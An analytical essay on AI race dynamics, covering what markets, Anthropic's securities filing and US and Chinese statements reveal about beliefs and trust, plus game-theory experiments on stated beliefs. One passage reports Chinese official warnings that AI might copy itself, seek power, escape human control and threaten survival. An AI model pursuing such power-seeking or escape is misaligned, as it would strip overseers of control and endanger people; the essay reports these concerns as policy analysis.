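Long-run trends in interest rates don't clearly show what investors expect from AI. Christensen and Rudebusch's *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (2026) reports that many estimates of the long-run real interest rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, which is what Hubinger's estimate would add. But the paper's own four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in three-day windows around AI news, so AI news doesn't explain the rise. AI companies' borrowing also affects rates. Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh, "Driving Up Long-Term Rates"* reports that big technology companies have issued more than $300 billion in bonds, and that the Federal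 Reserve Bank of Dallas compared the effect to increasing the supply of long-term government bonds by over 10%.

### Why a price is not one belief

Even a price that responded only to AI would be hard to turn into a probability. Suppose investors all think there is a 20% chance of an AI-driven upheaval, and a contract pays $100 if it happens. If the upheaval would leave them poor, making each dollar three times as valuable to them, the contract would cost about $43; if it would leave them rich, making each dollar a third as valuable, the contract would cost about $8. A modeller who read these prices as probabilities would report 43% or 8%, although every investor believes the chance is 20%.

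Prices also average the beliefs of investors who disagree. If half the money in a market belongs to investors who think a danger has a 5% probability and half to investors who think it has a 35% probability, a price that weights beliefs by money implies 20%, which nobody believes. If the more worried investors then lose money until they hold a quarter of the total, the implied probability falls to 12.5%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

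Extinction creates a different problem, because no asset pays anyone afterwards. If a share and a bond would each be worth $100 in a world that survives, a 20% chance of extinction lowers the value of each to $80. An investor would choose between them in the same way whether the chance was zero or 20%, so heavy buying of AI shares is no evidence that investors think AI is safe.

To test whether changing fears of extinction explain why yields fell, Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that mature on the same date. Both are equally worthless if nobody is left to collect, so a change in the chance of extinction can't alter their relative price. That price did move around model releases, at maturities of about nine years or more, so changing fears of extinction can't be the whole reason yields fell.

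The same problem affects what investors reward. A company that cared only about its share price would count extinction only as the loss of its future profits. In the two-sided race, this gives D = 0 and a critical risk of 1, so the company would race at any level of danger. It would take more care to avoid catastrophes that its shareholders would survive, because they would bear the losses.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

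In a securities filing, a company gives its own account of what could go wrong, and misleading investors there can be costly. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing has 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

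The filing's warnings are weak evidence of how likely the company thinks these events are. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they don't have to say how likely each one is. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

Revisions are more informative, because something must have prompted them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a passage about AI speeding up Anthropic's own research. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a major acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it said it had met a threshold in its safety policy. To meet that threshold, the company must either observe AI helping to double the pace of progress or expect it to.

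Anthropic disclosed a belief about the facts when it based that decision on "what we expect from future models". But it didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. An investor learns from the filing that Anthropic expects progress to double in speed, but can't work out a date for advanced AI.

In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic also repeats that it won't slow down alone, so investors are buying shares in a company that intends to keep up. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic must weigh its public mission against profit. The shares rose after the training delay, which is evidence against this.

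### One winner, several or none

High valuations can't show how many winners investors expect. If investors were sure that one of three equally matched companies would win $6 trillion, they would value each at $2 trillion. They would do the same if they expected each company to earn $2 trillion. A researcher could distinguish these cases by checking whether rivals' shares fall when one laboratory announces a breakthrough, as they should if investors expect only one winner. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to model releases in the S&P 500 index or in Nvidia's shares, but neither is a good test, because Nvidia sells chips to several of the rivals and the index covers companies across the whole market.

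Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds that bond yields fall around releases of closed models, which only their developers can copy, and rise around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. One reading is that investors expect closed models to enrich a few owners and open models to spread the gains. If so, they take the possibility of concentrated profits seriously, though not necessarily that of a single winner.

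On balance, investors seem to expect several large companies with uncertain profits, and few appear to be betting on a decisive prize. Real interest rates are far below the level that explosive growth would imply in the simple model, and fund managers worry more that companies will earn too little than that one will win everything. This evidence is indirect because there seems to be no published poll on how many winners investors expect.

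The number of winners strongly affects the incentive to race. The table keeps D = 9 and p = 0.2 and changes only the payoffs when AI is built safely. The figures for several winners and for no decisive prize are illustrative.

| Expected prize | Payoff to the winner | Payoff to the loser | Critical risk | Critical trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One winner | 1 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Several winners | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
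| No decisive prize | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

If there can be several winners, a side has less to fear from pausing alone, so it needs much less trust in the others. It is still tempted to race if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, because coming first is worth as much as it is with a single winner. Without a decisive prize, even a 3% chance of catastrophe makes a side prefer a joint pause.

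These effects would apply in full only if a developer shared its investors' view of the prize. If its leaders still believe there will be a single winner, investors' doubts affect them only by raising the cost of capital. A capital cost of 0.2 lowers the level of trust they need to 0.33, but they would need only 0.05 if they agreed that there was no decisive prize.

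## What the United States and China believe about each other

In a race between the United States and China, equilibrium requires each country's leaders to predict correctly what the other's will do. Neither government has published such a forecast, so researchers can only compare what each country is doing with what people in the other country say about it.

In the United States, the prediction that China won't slow down is often part of a short argument. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports often hearing it in conversations about AI safety. The argument is that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. This prediction amounts to zero trust in China. Thompson has often heard people in the industry defend American strategy this way just after saying they are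 not experts on China.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, presented this question in early 2025 as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. Part of the dispute is about the meaning of 通用人工智能, which the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, called for developing in spring 2023. The term can mean either artificial general intelligence or simply "general-purpose AI". A couple of months later, an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* explained the term by contrasting it with AI built for a single task, and described the technology as at an early stage. The industry ministry then included it in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects were to build data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building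 clusters of 100,000.

Later plans are similar. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Chinese government's main AI strategy, AI+, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. On AGI, the five-year plan of March 2026 contains only a pledge to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would require. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but their owners spread them across many small ones.

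The opposing case relies more on scientists and company founders. In February 2025 Gao Wen, who heads the Pengcheng Lab and once briefed President Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* that AI was in transition from "weak" to "strong", and called it the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, has called AGI the only meaningful thing to work on for the next ten years. Alibaba's Eddie Wu committed about $52 billion to cloud and AI hardware over three years and called AGI the company's ultimate goal, reasoning that wages make up half of the world's output. In September 2025 Wu set out a roadmap to superintelligence, in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself beyond human ability.

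The most revealing evidence is a leaked record of a closed meeting that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held with investors in May 2026. The record leaked in July, and one of the investing institutions confirmed it to 李 and 温 (*7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 2026). Liang said that DeepSeek works only on the main line towards AGI and that its consumer and business products are by-products. He also said that a full turn to commercial work was still very distant, which few founders would say just to raise money. According to the summary in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he expected that AI that can keep learning could develop its own next version.

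A race model treats China as one player, but Chinese officials may not share Liang's ambitions. Founders may be racing to AGI while officials see AI mainly as a tool for factories and hospitals. Many researchers are doubtful too. A Chinese professor interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that people in China consider an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, impossible or years away, and that the companies mostly want to make money.

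The sceptical case has weakened since ChinaTalk's debate. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by the American think tank CNAS, found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley.

### What China would do if America paused

Even a definite answer about Beijing's aims would not show how much the two governments trust each other. A government with no interest in AGI might refuse to pause because it wants better AI for its economy or dislikes foreign inspectors, while one that is racing might agree to pause because it fears the technology.

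The harm from misplaced trust also depends on how far behind China is. Liang told his investors that China trailed the United States by 12 to 18 months and was trying to catch up using a twentieth of the computing power. If he is right and Chinese laboratories keep their present pace, American companies could stop for a year without falling behind. In the same month, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put the American lead at several months or more. If the lead is six months, a one-year stop would put China six months ahead.

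However, an American pause might slow Chinese laboratories somewhat even without an agreement, because they would have no newer American models to copy. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that these laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American work on alignment and security. Anthropic attributes much of their progress to smuggled American chips and to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

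### Chinese warnings about losing control

Chinese regulators included loss of control in an AI safety framework in September 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). They wrote that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. In a new version a year later, they added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

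On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a stronger warning. Its author, writing as Qing Yuan, said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

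The warning is one sentence in a long essay mostly about misuse, inequality between countries and the slow pace of international rule-making. Qing Yuan gives no probability and doesn't ask anyone to slow down. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay is evidence that influential people in the party think the probability of catastrophe is above zero, but not that they think it is above their critical risk, the level at which they would prefer a joint pause.

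Qing Yuan blames unnamed countries for repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and says that trust between the great powers keeps falling as a result. The essay recommends that countries build trust by first working together on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. That could take many years, and an author who expected an intelligence explosion soon would probably want something faster, so the advice suggests either long timelines or very little trust.

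### American claims about China

Anthropic's essay describes two possible versions of 2028, when the company expects transformative AI to exist. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, and it leads by 12 to 24 months. In the second, it has done neither, and the two countries are nearly even. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks talks with China about safety would go best if the United States had a large lead.

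Anthropic's essay says much more about China's abilities and aims than about its likely conduct under an agreement, and it does not estimate how likely China would be to join a pause. It calls the Communist Party "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power, and cites automated surveillance in Xinjiang and the army's use of DeepSeek's models. As evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful, it reports that only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations as of last year. But a laboratory might skip such tests because it thinks its models are still too weak to be dangerous, in which case its current conduct would be a poor guide to what it would do with stronger ones.

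Anthropic would also gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Liang estimated that the United States already had a lead about as large as the one Anthropic was asking for.

American companies have promoted the idea of a race for years. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times.

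Transformer acknowledges that some of the people who tell this story sincerely believe it, and a claim can be true even if it helps sell something. But officials who hear it from several companies may not have received independent estimates, since the companies may be repeating each other or pursuing the same interest.

### How the call to slow down sounded in China

The Chinese response to Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development showed how hard it is to win a rival's trust with a statement. Two days after the essay appeared, the Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to hold back China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Later that week, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) said the American executives were calling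 for a slowdown to maintain "market dominance". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, was milder, saying that stoking fear and confrontation harms the global governance of AI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026).

Amodei had given them grounds for suspicion. In the same essay, he called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his claim that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world". An American might write such an essay out of fear of AI or only from a desire to beat China.

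By Bayes' rule, a Chinese official should learn little about American sincerity from a US proposal for a mutual slowdown that includes chip controls. Suppose the official thinks there is a 30% chance that the Americans sincerely want both sides to slow down. Sincere Americans would make this proposal with probability 0.9, and insincere ones with probability 0.8, because the chip controls would help them either way. The proposal then raises the official's estimate only to 33%. If it left out the chip controls, and insincere Americans would make it with probability only 0.3 while sincere ones would still make it with probability 0.9, the estimate would rise to 56%.

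Editorials in the Global Times may show what the party wants foreigners to think rather than what its leaders believe. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition", but ChinaTalk's believer dismisses this as diplomatic rhetoric. If each side treats the other's caution as a tactic, both can be afraid of AI without either knowing that the other is.

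American statements can also weaken the people in China who want more caution. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai just after its release, a Chinese participant said the plan made the work of those arguing for safety guardrails very hard. In a stag hunt, a false belief that China is racing can come true in this way, because American companies act on it by racing, which gives Chinese leaders good reason to race too. A modeller who began studying the race at that point would find that both sides had equilibrium beliefs.

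Relations had improved a little by November. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting gives little detail.

### Which of these beliefs researchers have surveyed

There is little survey evidence on what the two countries expect of each other. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) and an older poll in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* cover the American public. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* covers students at leading Chinese universities, but its questions were about the students' own preferences.

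| Who holds the belief | What it is about | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public | Which country is more advanced in AI | Three times as many say China as say the US, and many are unsure | Survey |
| American public | How likely it is that the two countries can cooperate on AI problems | Averages from 40% (surveillance) to 48% (aligning AI with human values) | Survey |
| Elite Chinese students | Whether the world should pause large AI systems for at least six months | 35% for, 43% against | Survey |
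| American leaders | Whether China would pause | Mostly doubtful | Inferred from statements and policies |
| Chinese leaders | Whether the US would pause | Mostly doubtful | Inferred from official essays and state media |
| Leaders of both countries | How dangerous the other side thinks AI is | Unknown | Inferred, if at all |

Only the last row describes a second-order belief in the strict sense, meaning what one actor thinks another believes. No published survey seems to have asked officials in either country about it. The closest result in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of American practitioners is a ranking of international coordination against other safety measures.

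Pew's result is a reason not to use the public's beliefs as a proxy for those of leaders. Most Americans who named a country thought China was ahead, whereas Trump said in September that "we're leading China in AI", and Liang, who is as well placed to judge as anyone in China, also thinks the US is ahead. The GovAI poll comes closer to measuring trust, but its question was whether the countries *can* cooperate. A respondent could answer 48% and still think it very unlikely that either country would give up a lead.

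### Three rivals misjudged

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's technology, whatever its actual state. Three episodes from the last century show how such beliefs can be mistaken and what happens as a result.

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, so the Allies had good reason to fear a German bomb. In 1942, leaders of the American effort thought Germany might be as much as a year ahead. That year, the German army decided nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war and handed the research to civilians, who never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, on which the United States spent about $2 billion.

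The Manhattan Project continued after an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left soon afterwards, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had other purposes, including the war with Japan. The German physicists had also misjudged their rival. British officers secretly recorded them in captivity in August 1945, when some at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

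In the missile gap case that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, the US Air Force feared hundreds of Soviet missiles, but the Soviet Union turned out to have four. The error helped John F. Kennedy, who campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960, and added to the pressure for a large American build-up. Satellite photographs had largely corrected the estimate by September 1961, yet the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Many historians think that Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for America's actual lead.

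Khrushchev's boasts were meant to make the Soviet Union look strong, and they encouraged the United States to arm. The US Air Force and OpenAI were each among those best placed to raise the alarm about a rival, and each had a reason to exaggerate. The Air Force stood to gain money and missiles from a high estimate of Soviet strength, and OpenAI stood to gain from Altman's claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project".

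**Biological weapons.** Here one side disbelieved a rival that had really stopped, whereas in the other two cases it overestimated a rival's progress. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and both superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. Many Soviet officials assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

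The United States may have added to the suspicion, because American double agents had been giving Soviet intelligence false information about secret weapons research. The treaty provided for no inspections to settle the matter. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and later wrote that the visit convinced him the American programme had ended.

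It is hard to tell how much the disbelief contributed to Soviet cheating. Soviet generals may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, and used the supposed American programme as an excuse. In that case the simple race was a prisoner's dilemma, in which a side cheats even if it fully trusts the other. If the disbelief did cause the cheating, the race was a stag hunt, in which a side cheats only when trust is missing. The record of Soviet conduct fits both accounts, and nobody surveyed Soviet officials in 1972.

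A unilateral pause in AI could meet the same disbelief. An American company that stopped training its largest models could show this to evaluators working inside it, but Chinese officials would have to trust the evaluators, and might still suspect that the US government was continuing the work elsewhere. American officials could also misread China, for example by taking an escaped Chinese model for a deliberate attack. In a paper on US–China relations, Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns of an environment "where failure can be mistaken for intent".

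### A survey of both sides

Climate researchers have measured the kind of beliefs that remain unmeasured for AI. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2019) used six surveys of the public, political elites and intellectual elites to study what people in the United States and China think others believe about climate change. Every group surveyed underestimated how many others held pro-climate views. Respondents also tended to assume that other people thought as they did (egocentric bias). In an experiment, support for climate policies rose after respondents revised their beliefs about what others thought.

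A survey on AI could use the same design. Researchers would ask American and Chinese officials for their own catastrophe probability and critical risk, then ask them to guess how officials in the other country had answered. Suppose 60% of the Chinese respondents would prefer a joint, inspected pause to racing, and the Americans guess 30% on average. The Americans would be underestimating Chinese willingness by 30 points. If Americans who want a pause guess 45% and those who don't guess 15%, their own views are probably influencing their guesses.

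Researchers can check respondents' guesses about the other country's answers as soon as both surveys close, so they can pay respondents for accuracy. Paying for accurate estimates of catastrophe would mean waiting for a disaster that respondents might not survive.

An American asked about "AGI" and a Chinese official asked about its Chinese translation, 通用人工智能, might have different technologies in mind, so it would be safer for the questions to describe what the system can do, such as carrying out AI research without human help.

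Getting honest answers from serving Chinese officials would be harder. Researchers could start with proxy respondents, such as scholars who advise the government and former officials who take part in unofficial talks between the two countries. They are probably more worried about AI and more open to cooperation than the leaders they would stand in for.

Opinions about climate change also differ from trust in an AI race. An American official could learn that most Chinese officials fear a catastrophe and still expect the Politburo to race, because it fears American dominance more or doubts that Washington would keep its word. So researchers would also have to ask each side how likely the other government would be to stop racing, with and without inspections.

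## Whether people act on the beliefs they report

Surveys of both governments would improve a forecast only if leaders acted on the beliefs they reported. An official whose critical trust is 0.44 could honestly report a trust of 0.6 and still choose to race. Experimenters have studied how often such mismatches occur by asking people what they expect an opponent to do and then observing what they choose.

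### Stated beliefs in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2002), 28 New York University undergraduates played a game 60 times in fixed pairs. Each player chose Green or Red, and the two payoffs always added to 8, so one player's gain was the other's loss. Before each choice, the students wrote down how likely their opponent was to choose each colour, and they earned up to 10 cents for accuracy under a scoring rule. A student in one of the two roles did best by choosing Green if the opponent was more than 40% likely to choose Green.

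About 75% of choices were best responses to the student's stated belief, compared with the 50% that random choice would produce. Nyarko and Schotter also calculated the best responses for students who expected opponents to repeat their last move, or to choose each colour as often as they had in the past. Actual choices matched each of these predictions only about 55% of the time. Stated beliefs therefore predicted students' choices better than beliefs inferred from the history of play.

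The stated beliefs were not especially accurate. Students earned an average of $4.26 for their predictions, and would have earned $4.43 by reporting how often the opponent had chosen each colour so far. But a researcher forecasting A's conduct needs to know what A believes, even if A is wrong. Nyarko and Schotter raise a more serious worry, that some people choose first and then state a belief that justifies the choice. If officials did this, their reported trust would still predict their conduct, but raising it wouldn't make them more willing to pause.

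Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, found much less consistency. Their participants played 14 different games once each, with three actions to choose from. Nearly half the time, the action a participant chose was not the best response to the belief that participant had stated. The stated beliefs also showed deeper strategic thinking than the actions did. An earlier version of the paper suggests that players paid more attention to their opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when playing.

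The same thing could mislead someone surveying governments. Suppose A puts the danger at 0.2 and knows that B puts it at 0.05, with D = 9 for both. When asked about B in the survey, A works out that B will race and reports a trust close to zero. When A has to act, it may think less carefully about B's incentives, treat B as equally likely to race or pause, and pause. A forecast based on the survey would then wrongly predict that A races, even though the survey measured A's belief correctly.

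*Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009) found that people acted on their stated beliefs more often in similar games. Across ten one-shot games, 67.2% of actions were best responses to those beliefs.

### Why the rates differ

Part of the variation comes from the number of actions available. A person choosing at random picks the best response half the time if there are two actions, but a third of the time if there are three. In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, Wolff and Folli (2024) list consistency rates from seven earlier studies, ranging from 52% in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's to 89% in Manski and Neri's, and add their own experiment with four actions. One way to compare the studies is to assume that some choices follow the stated belief and the rest are random.

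| Study | Actions available | Best responses to stated beliefs | Expected from random choice | Implied share of choices that follow beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 50% | 78% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% | 57% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 33% | 51% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |

On this measure, Rey-Biel's participants were as consistent as Nyarko and Schotter's, although their raw rate was lower. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's result still differs from both. *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games* (2005), an earlier draft of Rey-Biel's paper, offers three possible reasons for the difference. In the draft's games, the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total. Participants stated their beliefs by saying how many of ten opponents would choose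 each action, which many people find easier than giving a probability. All the payoffs were also small, simple numbers.

The fixed total can't be the main reason that Rey-Biel's players acted on their stated beliefs at a different rate from Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's. *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* (Schotter and Trevino, 2013) reports that Rey-Biel's published rate was 69.4% in games with a fixed total and 64.9% in games without one, a much smaller gap than the one between the two studies. The easier question and simpler payoffs may therefore matter more. A survey of officials could use a similarly easy question, such as "In how many of ten situations like this would your rival pause?"

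Some choices that count as inconsistent with a player's stated beliefs may only be cautious. In one game in Rey-Biel's draft, each player's equilibrium action paid the same whatever the opponent did. Although 72.5% of players chose it, only 47.5% of choices were best responses to the player's stated beliefs. So at least a quarter of the players took the sure payoff even though, by their own stated beliefs, a gamble would have paid more on average. Experimenters usually calculate best responses as if people cared only about their average winnings, so they count a player who turns down such a gamble out of caution as inconsistent.

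A government could depart from its best response for a similar reason. When D = 9 and p = 0.2, pausing can bring either the best or the worst payoff in the race, depending on what the rival does. A government that hates depending on its rival might therefore race even if its trust is well above 0.44.

People also seem to follow their beliefs less when both players could gain from restraint. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, studied games in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or continue. Players maximised their payoffs given their stated beliefs less often when an efficient outcome was available outside equilibrium than when the total payoff was fixed. An AI race is more like the first kind of game. But Schotter and Trevino describe a sequential prisoner's dilemma experiment in which first movers almost always best responded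 to their beliefs about the second mover. The number of choices and the difficulty of the calculation may matter more than whether the players' interests conflict.

### Beliefs that people are unsure of

Wolff and Folli blame much of the inconsistency on people's uncertainty about their own beliefs. They asked 55 participants to choose one of four boxes, and paid them €7 if a randomly drawn earlier participant had chosen a different box. Before choosing, participants saw anything from none to all of the 360 earlier choices. More information didn't make them more consistent on average, because information that contradicted what they already thought could make them less sure.

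Wolff and Folli propose that people have a range of plausible probabilities in mind and draw one each time they need it, so they may use one number when they act and another when they answer a question. In a further experiment, Wolff and Folli asked participants for the same belief twice, seven seconds apart and with no new information, and participants often gave different answers.

Suppose an official's trust could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, with every value equally likely. The average is 0.5, which is above the critical trust of 0.44, so the official should pause. But an official who draws a single value when making the decision will race 36% of the time. If the range were 0.45 to 0.55, the same official would always pause. Manski's advice to let respondents give a range could help researchers predict which officials will act on their answers.

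People may be more likely to act on beliefs they hold strongly. Schotter and Trevino describe a study in which people who gave one action a probability above 85% acted on that belief 70% to 85% of the time, more often than people with middling beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found the opposite, so the pattern may depend on the game.

### Allowing for mistakes in a forecast

A modeller can allow for inconsistency by making the action with the higher expected payoff more likely rather than certain. Nyarko and Schotter used such a rule, and it predicted their students' choices best when it was given stated beliefs. In the race with D = 9 and p = 0.2, the expected payoff from pausing is only 0.1 points higher than from racing at a trust of 0.5, but 0.82 points higher at a trust of 0.9. Under one version of the rule, with its sensitivity to payoffs set at 3, a side would pause 57% of the time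 at a trust of 0.5 and 92% of the time at 0.9. A survey answer close to the critical trust is therefore a poor guide to what a side will do.

If one side doesn't always act on its beliefs, that also affects what the other should do. Suppose A knows that B's beliefs favour a pause, but thinks B will follow them only 75% of the time. A's trust can then be at most 0.75. With D = 9, A should pause only if the danger is at least 0.13, compared with 0.10 if B always followed its beliefs. If both sides' beliefs favour a pause and each side independently follows them 75% of the time, both will pause only 56% of the time, and only one will pause 38% of the time.

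Players in a repeated game may also have good reason to depart from the best response in a single round. Schotter and Trevino describe a 20-round experiment by Hyndman and others in which only some pairs settled into equilibrium. Every pair that reached equilibrium included a "teacher", who kept choosing the equilibrium action even while it was a bad reply to what the teacher expected the opponent to do, and the opponent eventually learned to expect it. An AI company that slowed down despite low trust might likewise be trying to change what its rivals expect. A researcher would need to ask the company what it thinks its rivals will do later as well as next.

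Asking people about their beliefs could change what they do. Schotter and Trevino found little sign of this in several simple matrix games. But in experiments where people contribute money to a shared fund, asking about beliefs lowered contributions in one study, raised them in another and made no difference in a third. Researchers who surveyed officials repeatedly could check for an effect by leaving some officials out of the early rounds.

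### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a game designed to resemble an AI race. They paired participants recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs. Each person ran a company and in every round chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so the average length was nine rounds.

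If both players chose Safe in a round, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the pair's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no such risk.

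The simplest strategies in this game are to choose Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. The table gives their expected payoffs, calculated from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas, and the critical trust that follows if these are the only two strategies.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
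| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Critical trust for choosing Safe | Out of reach | 0.68 | 0.03 |

When the maximum risk is below about 52%, the only equilibrium is for both players to always choose Unsafe. Between about 52% and 92%, there are two equilibria, as in a stag hunt: both players always choose Safe, or both always choose Unsafe. Above about 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to always choose Safe.

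Players could also react to each other, which changes the equilibria. Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always choosing Safe is then never an equilibrium, because a rival can win by choosing Unsafe once. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a single Unsafe move against an always-Safe player carries only a 10% risk of losing everything and has an expected payoff of about 99, compared with about 59 for a tie. With all four strategies available, players choose Unsafe throughout in the equilibria at maximum risks of 10% and 60%. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start Safe and then copy each other.

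Both sets of calculations imply that people should be much more cautious when the maximum risk is 90% than when it is 60%. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted this before collecting the data, but after the first round, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. The rate was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, a treatment the researchers added after seeing how people behaved in the first two. People's willingness to take risks, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

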